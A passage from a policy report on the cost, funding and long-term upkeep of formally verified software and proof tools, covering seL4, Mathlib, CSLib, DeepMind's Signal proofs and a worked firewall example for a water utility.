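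The measure is unreliable for comparing teams. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) says published projects often have 3 to 10 lines of proof per line of code. HACL*, which uses an automatic solver, has fewer than two lines of source per line of output. The xv6 proof has 240 lines per line of code, partly because the agents often spelled out each step instead of calling a general search command. Spelling out the steps also made the proof faster to check. An agent later translated the whole development into Lean, where it was half as long.

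Programs of similar length can also need proofs of very different lengths. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), the accepted proof for a 55-line Rust program took 1,167 lines, because the theorem compared two runs of the program through six loop components. The accepted proof for a 50-line Rust program that rearranges a matrix took only 366 lines.

Cost may also grow faster than the size of the program. Klein and colleagues found three relationships in seL4:

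- The length of the specification grows in proportion to the length of the code.
- The length of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement, measured by how many definitions it uses.
- Effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof.

If these relationships held together, doubling the size of a program would quadruple the effort and double the cost per thousand lines, so a funder couldn't just multiply seL4's figure by the size of a larger system. Klein and colleagues warn that they measured different things in each study, so the three results may not combine this way. The second relationship held well in only about 50 of roughly 200 entries in the Archive of Formal Proofs, though software verification was well represented among them. They also counted only the definitions that each proof turned out to need, which nobody knows exactly before writing the proof.

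The amount a person has to read is a more useful measure for deciding whether to trust a result. Rocq checks the 1.6 million lines of the xv6 development, but a person has to judge whether the main theorem states the right property. Its statement depends on 4,627 lines of definitions written for the project, plus an existing model of the processor. That is still a lot to read, but an agent's clumsy proof doesn't add to it.

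None of these units can compare Mathlib with seL4. Mathlib contains no program whose lines could serve as the denominator, and its users value the range of definitions and theorems they can reuse, so adding a well-designed theory makes the library both longer and better. seL4's users want strong theorems about a particular kernel, and a shorter proof of the same theorems would serve them just as well. Their upkeep also differs. Mathlib changes mostly because its contributors improve it, while seL4's proofs change when the kernel gains a feature or support for a new processor.

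### Does a project need users to outlive its funder?

seL4, CompCert and HACL* all had outside users before their original funding or team changed, and all three survived. Larger studies of open source software also find that users help. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, examined 1,932 popular projects on GitHub. For each one they identified the smallest group of developers who were the main authors of at least half the files. In 57% of the projects this was a single person.

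In 315 projects, all the main developers eventually left. New ones took over 128 of these projects (41%), usually one person per project and in most cases within a year. Avelino and colleagues asked the new developers why they had taken over. Of the 32 who answered, 17 said they were using the software themselves, and only about four said they were paid.

Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned*, studied 18,247 scientific projects. They treated a project as abandoned if nobody had changed its code in the last six months of their data, and estimated how different characteristics affected that risk. Projects with more downstream users had a lower risk, with a hazard ratio of 0.78. (A ratio below 1 means a lower risk at any given time, after allowing for the other characteristics.)

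But a project can survive without anyone depending on it. Isabelle's developers repair every entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs, although most are not used by any other entry. In the study of scientific software, infrastructure projects were the longest-lived type even after accounting for downstream users, and only 37% of them had detectable downstream users.

Having many users doesn't guarantee that a project will have enough maintainers. Avelino and colleagues point out that OpenSSL, a cryptographic library on about two thirds of web servers, had a single maintainer until a serious bug drew attention to it in 2014. Users also need permission to take over, and five of the rescuers said that getting access to the main repository had been a barrier. New maintainers of verified software also need to understand the proofs, or they may keep the code running without updating the proofs.

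### Who pays in the tenth year?

Grants tend to pay for a first proof and then stop, as with HACMS and DeepSpec. Most exceptions involve institutions that employ people permanently. Inria has employed CompCert's lead developer for more than twenty years, and academic salaries have supported Mizar for even longer. Government agencies have also kept paying for seL4 long after its first proof, though mainly to add features and support new processors.

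The study of scientific software gives limited support to the idea that permanent institutions matter. Projects with government participants had a lower risk of abandonment (0.86), while those with academic participants had a slightly higher one (1.08). Malviya Thakur and colleagues suggest that academic commitments are often short, but they identified academics by email addresses ending in .edu, which misses academics at German and British universities. Projects that mentioned a paper or a grant lasted longer (0.90), but the study counted papers and grants together, so it can't show whether the money helped.

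*Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) summarises earlier research in which donations to open source projects did not consistently increase development activity. It also mentions the Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body that funds existing open infrastructure, so governments can pay for upkeep when they make it someone's job.

AI may greatly reduce the work of maintaining a proof in its tenth year. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used AI agents to move their proofs to a new version of xv6 26 times. In the 25 cases they could measure, the median update took 35 minutes and two prompts. The slowest took about 12 hours, because the new code included an extra check and the specification had to change. Adding reply capabilities to seL4 took about a person-year of proof repair, though that was a far larger change than most of these. Kaashoek and Zeldovich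 were also still working on the project every day when they made the updates. Nobody has yet tested how well agents do when a stranger takes over a project ten years later.

### Credit, salary and dull work

Credit motivates people to contribute new work, such as entries for the Archive of Formal Proofs, more than it motivates them to repair old work. Donaldson says that building tools can be risky for an academic career because computer science departments undervalue it. Renaissance Philanthropy says the Mathlib Initiative decided to hire professional reviewers because of the limits of relying on volunteers.

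A salary doesn't guarantee that someone will do the dull work, though. *How Are Paid and Volunteer Open Source Developers Different?* (2024) found that in the Rust project, paid developers on the edge of the community spent more of their effort on new features than volunteers did. Their employers presumably wanted those features. In Rust's newer maintainer jobs, by contrast, the work is to help other contributors. Matsakis says this can include a large clean-up that everyone wants but nobody has time for.

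Volunteers have reviewed contributions to Mathlib for years with little credit or pay, so salaried staff are not always the better choice. Mathlib and Isabelle also have similar rules that whoever breaks something must repair it, so people who mainly wanted to make an improvement also do the repairs it requires.

Whether a repair gets done is best explained by whether someone is clearly responsible for it and has time to do it. A salary provides the time, but an employer can still assign the person to other work. Reviewing is harder to assign by rule because no single contributor caused the backlog, which is probably why Mathlib needed to pay for it.

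Paying people can also have side effects. *Systematic Literature Review of Commercial Participation in Open Source Software* (2024) lists six studies that discuss a loss of volunteers when companies get involved and thirteen that discuss reduced openness. These counts don't measure how common or serious the problems are, but the possibility of such problems is a reason for Mathlib's maintainers to keep control over what enters the library.

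### Is one large donor worse than none?

A project with one large donor can grow to a size that nobody else will pay for. *Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2025) cites research that found more than half of the companies that joined a given version of OpenStack, a cloud computing system, later withdrew. It warns that a company can leave more suddenly than an individual, and that a project often struggles to survive after losing a company that dominated it. The seL4 team's experience in 2021 fits this description.

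Yet seL4 would have been worse off with no donor, because without years of public salaries there would have been no proof to rescue. The GitHub study offers a useful comparison, since most open source projects have no financial backing. Most of the projects in the study that lost their main developers never recovered. Two rescuers told Avelino and colleagues that losing the main developers mattered less for their projects because a company backed them.

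Some turnover among core developers is normal. *Myth* (2024), a paper on the loss of core developers, describes a study of 18 open source projects in which every core developer took at least one break and 45% stopped contributing for a year or more. Relying on a large donor is riskiest when the donor also employs the people who understand the work, as Data61 did at seL4. Losing Alex Gerko's support would therefore probably do more damage to Lean, whose developers depend on such gifts for their jobs, than to Mathlib.

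Accepting a large gift seems better than refusing it, as long as other people are allowed to continue the work and some of them know how. This is a judgement from a few cases, because no study here compares projects that have one donor with similar projects that have none.

### Missing failures and changing costs

All eight cases are well known, which makes them a biased sample. Teams that give up on a proof rarely publish its costs. The larger studies also leave out many failures. Malviya Thakur and colleagues included only projects with more than 300 recorded changes, at least three authors and some activity after November 2018. Avelino and colleagues started with the most popular projects and dropped those with less than two years of history. Young and obscure projects probably fail more often.

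A funder's budget has to cover failed projects as well as successful ones. If a successful project costs S, a failed one costs F, and a share p of projects succeed, the funder spends an average of S + F(1 − p)/p for each success. If half the projects fail and failures cost as much as successes, that average is 2S. At seL4's rate, the funder would then pay for 4.7 person-years per thousand lines instead of 2.4.

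*Vero* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can build fully verified code repositories, found that unfinished runs cost more than finished ones because the agents kept working on proofs they never completed. GPT-5.5 at a high effort setting completed 27 repositories for $2,865, or $106 per completed repository, including the cost of failed runs. At a medium setting it spent only $928 but completed just two, or $464 each.

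The sponsors' budgets also differ too much for us to tell which type of organisation works best. DARPA spent more on HACMS in its peak year than the Lean FRO has received in all its known gifts. If HACMS produced more demonstrations, its budget may explain that better than its contracts or deadlines. DeepSpec had less money than HACMS but also a different purpose, so comparing those two doesn't isolate the effect of organisation type either.

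Better records would make these projects easier to compare. Jeffery, Staples and colleagues (2015) listed basic measurements and data sources that researchers could use to study productivity in formal methods, but few of the projects in the table publish measurements that systematic. Kaashoek and Zeldovich counted their prompts, computing and repairs in unusual detail, but about 9% of their agent sessions were missing because the software deletes transcripts after 30 days.

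Costs from older projects are now a poor guide to the price of writing proofs. Donaldson dates a step change in AI's ability to write them to the leading models of late 2025, and the xv6 and Fermat proofs both came after that. The older costs are a better guide to the work that people still have to do, such as checking that a theorem is meaningful. Near the end of the xv6 project, the authors asked an agent whether the work was finished and learned that the theorem about surviving crashes was meaningless. It assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it didn't cover files that users had saved. An agent had recorded this in a design document that the authors hadn't read in full.

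## Which organizations could build what provable safety needs

In November 2026 Google DeepMind published proofs about the code behind Signal, the encrypted messaging app. Five people did the work in four weeks, using AI agents that wrote every line of proof. Less than seven months earlier, a nonprofit and the Lean FRO had invited universities, companies and volunteers to verify Signal together.

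An AI company can therefore now build a first version of some verified software faster than any of the older organisations can. Maintaining that software for ten years and deciding what to prove are separate jobs. The five kinds of infrastructure that provable safety needs suit different organisations, and most need one organisation to build them and another to maintain them.

### Checkers and libraries

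Several small teams should build proof checkers separately, because a second checker is most useful when it doesn't have the same bugs as the first. Universities and individual programmers are well suited to this, since a new checker makes a good research project. A standing foundation would be a good organization to maintain these checkers, because its paid staff can drop other work when somebody reports a soundness bug.

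Such a foundation could collect money from many companies. Amazon Web Services and Alpha-Omega, a cross-industry fund for open source security, already support security work on the Rust programming language, according to the Rust Foundation's *An AI Security Engineer in Residence for the Rust Ecosystem*.

Libraries need more coordination. The most relevant new one is CSLib, which aims to do for computer science what Mathlib does for mathematics. In *CSLib*, Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) describe a collection of algorithms, models of computation and logics for writing specifications, along with an intermediate language called Boole. They hope to translate programs from languages such as Rust and C++ into Boole, then prove properties of them in Lean.

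CSLib's method for measuring running time shows why experts have to review such a library. The programmer adds a "tick" wherever a sorting program compares two items. A theorem then states that merge sort uses at most n⌈log₂ n⌉ ticks to sort n items, which is 10,000 for a list of 1,000. If the programmer forgets a tick, Lean still accepts the proof, but the count is too low. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and plan to add stricter methods.

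A six-person steering group raises money for CSLib and sets its direction, while a separate group of maintainers decides what enters the library. Three members of the steering group work at Amazon and two at Google DeepMind, though three of these five also work elsewhere. The sixth member, lead maintainer Fabrizio Montesi, works at neither company. CSLib doesn't seem to have published a budget.

The CSLib group expected to cover most of what undergraduates learn about algorithms and computation by the end of 2026. It wants CSLib to have enabled the complete verification of at least one substantial real system by the end of 2027.

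This is a good structure for building a library, because companies can pay for new material without controlling the definitions. CSLib will need paid reviewers to maintain it, as Mathlib did, because people review every contribution and AI tools can only advise. CSLib also depends on Mathlib, as Montesi (2026) notes, so changes to Mathlib can break it. If AI-written contributions arrive faster than people can review them, CSLib could reserve human review for definitions and theorem statements, where Lean can't detect a mistake.

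### Verified software

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report that DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean about Signal's code. People have to trust another 26,000 lines, of which about 8,000 describe how the processor's instructions behave. The proofs apply to the compiled program, so users don't have to trust the Rust compiler.

They cover how two people's devices agree on encryption keys and keep replacing them. For example, an attacker who steals the current keys loses access to later messages after the next key update, unless the attacker actively interferes with that update. As a test, the researchers put two old vulnerabilities back into a copy of the code, and the system proved both versions insecure.

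The proofs leave out group chats, Signal's servers, key generation and people who use several devices, according to anoni.net's *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026). They also assume that the basic cryptographic functions work as specified.

The earlier community project is called Signal Shot. The Beneficial AI Foundation, a nonprofit, announced it with the Lean FRO in Paris in April 2026. In *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, Tegmark (2026) presented the plan:

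1. One group models Signal's protocols and proves that they are secure. Another translates Signal's Rust functions into Lean and proves that they compute the right results.
2. The participants connect the two sets of proofs.
3. They extend the work to whole sessions and to combinations of protocols.

DeepMind has done much of the first two stages, at least for one-to-one chats. But the foundation is also verifying the kind of low-level arithmetic that DeepMind's proofs assume is correct. One function stores a large number as five 64-bit pieces. Its specification requires that the output equal the input modulo a fixed prime and that each piece stay within a stated bound.

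Signal Shot's budget doesn't seem to be public. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes the foundation as funding the proofs, and the company plans to take part. The foundation paid only $360,300 to two grantees in 2024, according to an AI-written profile on the website Impala, so it probably relies on partners with their own funding.

DeepMind's proofs apply to one compiled version of Signal's code. A new release needs new proofs, and a new compiler may too, because it can produce different machine code from the same source. DeepMind has published everything but doesn't seem to have promised updates.

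Signal's engineers already maintain a more modest set of proofs, which cover the core of its newer post-quantum code. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* explains that the proofs run automatically and raise an error if a change to the code could, for example, make it crash. The best arrangement is probably for an AI company or a fixed-term team to build the first proof and for the software's owner to maintain it, with a specialist firm on contract.

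Many important open source libraries have no owner with time for this work. Bradley and Sastry's *The Great Refactor* proposes a focused research organization that would use AI to rewrite 100 million lines of such code in Rust before 2030. They estimate that around 70% of the vulnerabilities in code written in languages like C come from memory errors, which Rust mostly prevents.

The project still had to secure $100 million, according to a summary of an IEEE Spectrum article on daily.dev. That is $1 per line, compared with $362 for seL4, but it provides much less assurance, because a firewall written in Rust can still let the wrong messages through.

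A fixed-term organisation suits a large code translation with a clear end. Afterwards, however, the same overstretched maintainers would have to look after code in a language they may not know. A plan for the Great Refactor should therefore include money for maintainers after 2030. Raising $100 million would be hard, but Convergent Research has secured almost $400 million for its organisations since 2021, according to Renaissance Philanthropy.

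### Models and specifications

Companies that design processors are well placed to model them. They know what each instruction is meant to do, can test the model against real chips, and can update it with each new design. Models of physical systems are harder to share. A public research institute could build the common parts, such as a modelling language or a general theory of pumps and pipes, and ARIA's toolkit is an attempt at this, but only the operator of a particular plant can keep that plant's model accurate.

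The US National Science Foundation's Tech Labs programme could pay for the common parts. NSF designed it for technical problems that university and industry laboratories can't easily solve alone. Awards are worth $10 million to $50 million a year for at least four years (Jared Klein, *NSF Tech Labs Will Award Up to $50 Million Per Year*, 2026). The smallest award would therefore total at least $40 million, more than three times the Lean FRO's known gifts.

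AIP's science policy news service reported that NSF expected to select teams in the first half of 2026, but NSF doesn't seem to have announced any awards. It planned to fully fund two to four teams per topic, so a verification team's chances depend on the choice of topics. According to Granted AI, which sells software for grant applicants, the programme aims to produce platforms ready for private investment. A free modelling language may never attract investors, so it would need another funder after the award ended.

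Small nonprofits can build tools for specifications, and standards bodies can maintain the specifications themselves. Atlas Computing, a small nonprofit, is developing an AI tool that generates, reviews and validates specifications of computer code. Schmidt Sciences' *Evan Miyazono* describes support for this work. Atlas also studies possible uses of formal verification and tries to interest funders in it. Alexandre Rademaker, one of CSLib's technical leads, works there. Atlas doesn't have the authority to decide how much risk the public should accept, so a standards body would have to approve the specifications.

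### A firewall for a water company

Suppose a water company wants a verified firewall between its office network and the computers that control its pumps. The firewall may let a message through only if the company's rules permit it. A firewall that blocks everything would satisfy this requirement, so every permitted message must also arrive within ten milliseconds. Finally, no sequence of permitted messages may make a tank overflow.

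To prove the last requirement, the company needs a model of the tank. Suppose the pump raises the water at most 2 cm a minute, and an alarm sounds when the water is 60 cm below the rim. The pump stops unless it keeps receiving messages, and the firewall blocks those messages 25 minutes after the alarm. So the water can rise at most 50 cm after the alarm, and the company can prove that the tank won't overflow.

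Engineers also need secure remote access to the plant. Galois' *High Voltage* describes an ongoing attempt to verify a similar component. Galois and the AI company Math, Inc., with funding from the research organisation RAND, are trying to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, the part of Linux's networking code that sets up an encrypted connection. They want to prove that the code follows the protocol and has no memory errors.

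The work on the firewall could be divided like this:

| Part | Who could build it | Who re-proves it after a change | Who pays in year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel that isolates the firewall's programs | seL4's developers, who already have | Proofcraft or a similar firm | The firewall's maker, through a support contract |
| Message filter | The firewall's maker, using AI agents | The maker's engineers | Water companies, through annual fees |
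| Encrypted remote access | A short project like High Voltage | The code's maintainers, with specialists | The maker and a shared security fund |
| Proof checker and libraries | Lean's and Mathlib's developers | The same developers | A foundation with several donors |
| Model of the processor and network card | The chipmaker | The firewall's maker, using the chipmaker's new model | Buyers, through the price of the chip |
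| Model of tanks and pumps | The water company and the pump's manufacturer | The water company | Its customers |
| Minimum requirements | A standards body and the regulator | The firewall's maker, after the body revises the text | A levy on water companies |

How much has to be proved again depends on the change. If the water company adds a rule, the proof of the filter still holds, as long as that proof covers every possible set of rules. The company must still check that the new rule can't make a tank overflow.

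A new network card causes more trouble, because seL4's proofs assume that devices behave correctly, and the firewall's maker has to show that the new card and its driver meet that assumption.

The most dangerous change may be to the hardware alone. If the company installs a pump that raises the water by 3 cm a minute, the level can rise by 75 cm in 25 minutes and the tank will overflow. Every proof will still compile, because the model describes the old pump. The company therefore needs a rule that no one may replace a pump without updating the model.

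The cost per plant in year ten depends on how many plants share the firewall. Five engineers would cost about $1.7 million a year at the Lean FRO's upper rate. That would be roughly $830 per plant if 2,000 plants used the firewall, but $83,000 if only 20 did.

The plants can't share the work on their own models in this way. If each of the 2,000 models took an engineer two weeks a year, the total would be 83 person-years a year, compared with five for the shared software.

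### Is proof infrastructure the wrong thing to fund?

Some parts of the firewall took more work than others, which leads to the main objection to funding proof infrastructure. AI has made proofs much easier to produce, but it hasn't done the same for faithful models of the world or specifications of harm. Better checkers and larger libraries might therefore speed up the part of the work that is already fast.

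DeepMind's proofs and a project described in Lean FRO slides are good evidence for the first half of this. In that project, Ilya Sergey used AI to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs. (A borrow checker controls which parts of a program may use or change the same data.) The 39,000-line project took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI.

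Reading specifications hasn't become as fast. An expert who carefully checked 260 lines a day would need 100 working days to read the 26,000 lines that DeepMind's proofs assume to be correct, which is as much work as five people do in four weeks. AI can help here too. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes DeepMind's explanation that agents audited the proof and selected 1% of the codebase for people to check. But people then have to rely on the agents to select the right 1%.

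A correct component is also of limited use if attackers target something else. In April 2026, thieves took $292 million in an incident involving KelpDAO's bridge, a system for moving assets between blockchains. Runtime Verification found that every audited component on the blockchain had behaved as specified. The attackers had compromised the operations around those components.

An AI system's surroundings include people and most of the physical world. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that formal world models "remain challenging to construct." Harm is also hard to specify, even for the water company. The company can forbid overflowing tanks, but an AI system that advises its staff could make people ill without breaking any rule someone had thought to write. A proof might even make matters worse if people trusted it more than they would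 have trusted ordinary tests.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model needs only enough detail for the specification and the setting, and that where possible it should overestimate what could go wrong. This approach would handle some of these cases. For example, the water company could assume that any pump might raise the water by 4 cm a minute and cut the limit to 14 minutes. The level could then rise by at most 56 cm, so the proof would also cover the new 3 cm pump. However, the firewall would sometimes stop a pump unnecessarily.

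This works less well for a general-purpose chatbot. A cautious model would have to include almost anything users might do with its answers, and probably no useful chatbot could pass. The method suits AI systems with a narrow job and few ways to affect the world.

In research on formalizing intent, Lahiri describes two ways to measure a specification using examples of correct behaviour. A specification is sound if it accepts all the examples. A program measures completeness by changing the examples' outputs to wrong ones and counting how many the specification rejects.

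If half of the firewall's wrong outputs let a forbidden message through and the other half drop a permitted one, the first requirement alone has a completeness of 50%, because it rules out only the outputs that let forbidden messages through. Adding the second requirement, that permitted messages must arrive, raises completeness to 100%.

Early results are encouraging. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that asks users about cases where their request is ambiguous. In a study of 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code that they correctly evaluated from 40% to 84%. In a collection of real bugs in Java programs, AI-written statements about what a function should return caught one in eight.

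These methods need someone who can recognise the right answer. A water engineer can tell whether a message should get through, but nobody can judge as confidently whether an AI system's advice will harm a town over ten years. The people affected may also disagree about what counts as harm.

So most new public money should probably go to models and specifications. Checkers and libraries need far less, since a team of five costs under $2 million a year, but they still need support because a bug in a checker could undermine proofs about even the best model. Private investment won't necessarily fill either gap. *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* warns that venture capital for formal methods doesn't lead to AI security by default, because somebody has to apply the tools to AI security problems.

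### Other ways to organise the work

A government could give all of this to one permanent institute. The institute would be clearly responsible for the work, and it could employ modellers, proof engineers and reviewers for long enough to learn from one another. It could also impose common definitions, which ARIA's 22 theory projects may find hard to agree on. But the seL4 team's experience with Data61 shows the risk of relying on a single employer. That risk would be smaller if the institute's funding lasted ten years or more and its licences let others continue the work.

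A federation of libraries is less vulnerable. CSLib, Mathlib and the owners of verified programs would each maintain their own part and agree only on how the parts fit together. The Beneficial AI Foundation's VeriLib tools are a step in this direction. They convert information from projects in Rust, Lean and Verus (a tool for verifying Rust programs) to one format. This information includes which functions have specifications, which proofs are unfinished and what each project assumes. CSLib plans to link its collection of verified code to VeriLib.

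A common format can show a gap between two libraries, but someone still has to prove that their definitions agree. In a federation, this work can easily go unassigned, as seems to have happened with DeepSpec's connecting proofs. A federation would need a small central budget to fund such proofs.

AI companies are best placed to build things quickly. They have the best models and plenty of computing power, and DeepMind needed only five people for a project that Signal Shot had planned as a community effort. The two projects also have ties to each other. Samuel Schlesinger of Google, who co-wrote DeepMind's paper, is among Signal Shot's listed collaborators, and two of his co-authors belong to CSLib's steering group.

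Companies might choose famous targets and move on after the announcement. Funders could pay them to build the less glamorous parts too, and require them to give a named keeper the proof scripts, prompts and build instructions.

Public procurement is the best way to keep proofs maintained ten years into a project. If governments required water companies to buy firewalls with up-to-date proofs, manufacturers would have to keep re-proving their firewalls to stay in the market. A large market would also bring the price down. HACMS's tools found few buyers in the defence industry, so contracts would have to require the proofs. A buyer who asks only for "a proof" may get a correct proof of something trivial, so contracts would also have to include a specification that the manufacturer didn't choose.

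### Who should own the specifications and pay for the checkers?

A public body should own any specification that protects people other than the buyer and seller. For the firewall, this means a standards committee that includes water companies, security experts, the regulator and consumers. The committee should publish each version, explain changes and let anyone report a gap. The water company can own the rules for its plant, as long as they are at least as strict as the committee's.

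AI companies may know the most about how their systems fail, so they should help draft the safety specifications, but they shouldn't have the final decision. In the Signal project, DeepMind's researchers wrote the specifications with AI models, and human experts reviewed each one. That was reasonable because Signal had already set its own security goals, and DeepMind was checking another organisation's software. An AI company that wrote the safety specification for its own system would have an incentive to leave out whatever it couldn't prove.

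Companies can fund proof checkers with less risk. A checker applies fixed rules, so a university or a competitor can recheck the same proof with a different checker. AI companies are also good at finding bugs in checkers, as OpenAI's Daniel Selsam did in August.

Money can still influence which bugs the developers fix first and when they tell the public. *Why Lean?* (de Moura, 2026) describes the Lean FRO as "Controlled by no single company", and its rules may well ensure that. But Amazon is both its largest donor and de Moura's employer. Capping any one donor's share of the budget, perhaps at a third, would make the independence easier to believe. A government should also fund at least one checker whose developers take no money from AI companies.

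The rules should be stricter for AI systems that review specifications. Two AI reviewers may reasonably disagree about whether a formal statement captures what people meant by "safe", while two checkers that follow the same logic should agree about a proof. If the company under review supplies the reviewing model, outsiders can't easily tell whether its judgement is biased. The standards committee should therefore choose the reviewers itself, use models from more than one company and have people make the final decision.
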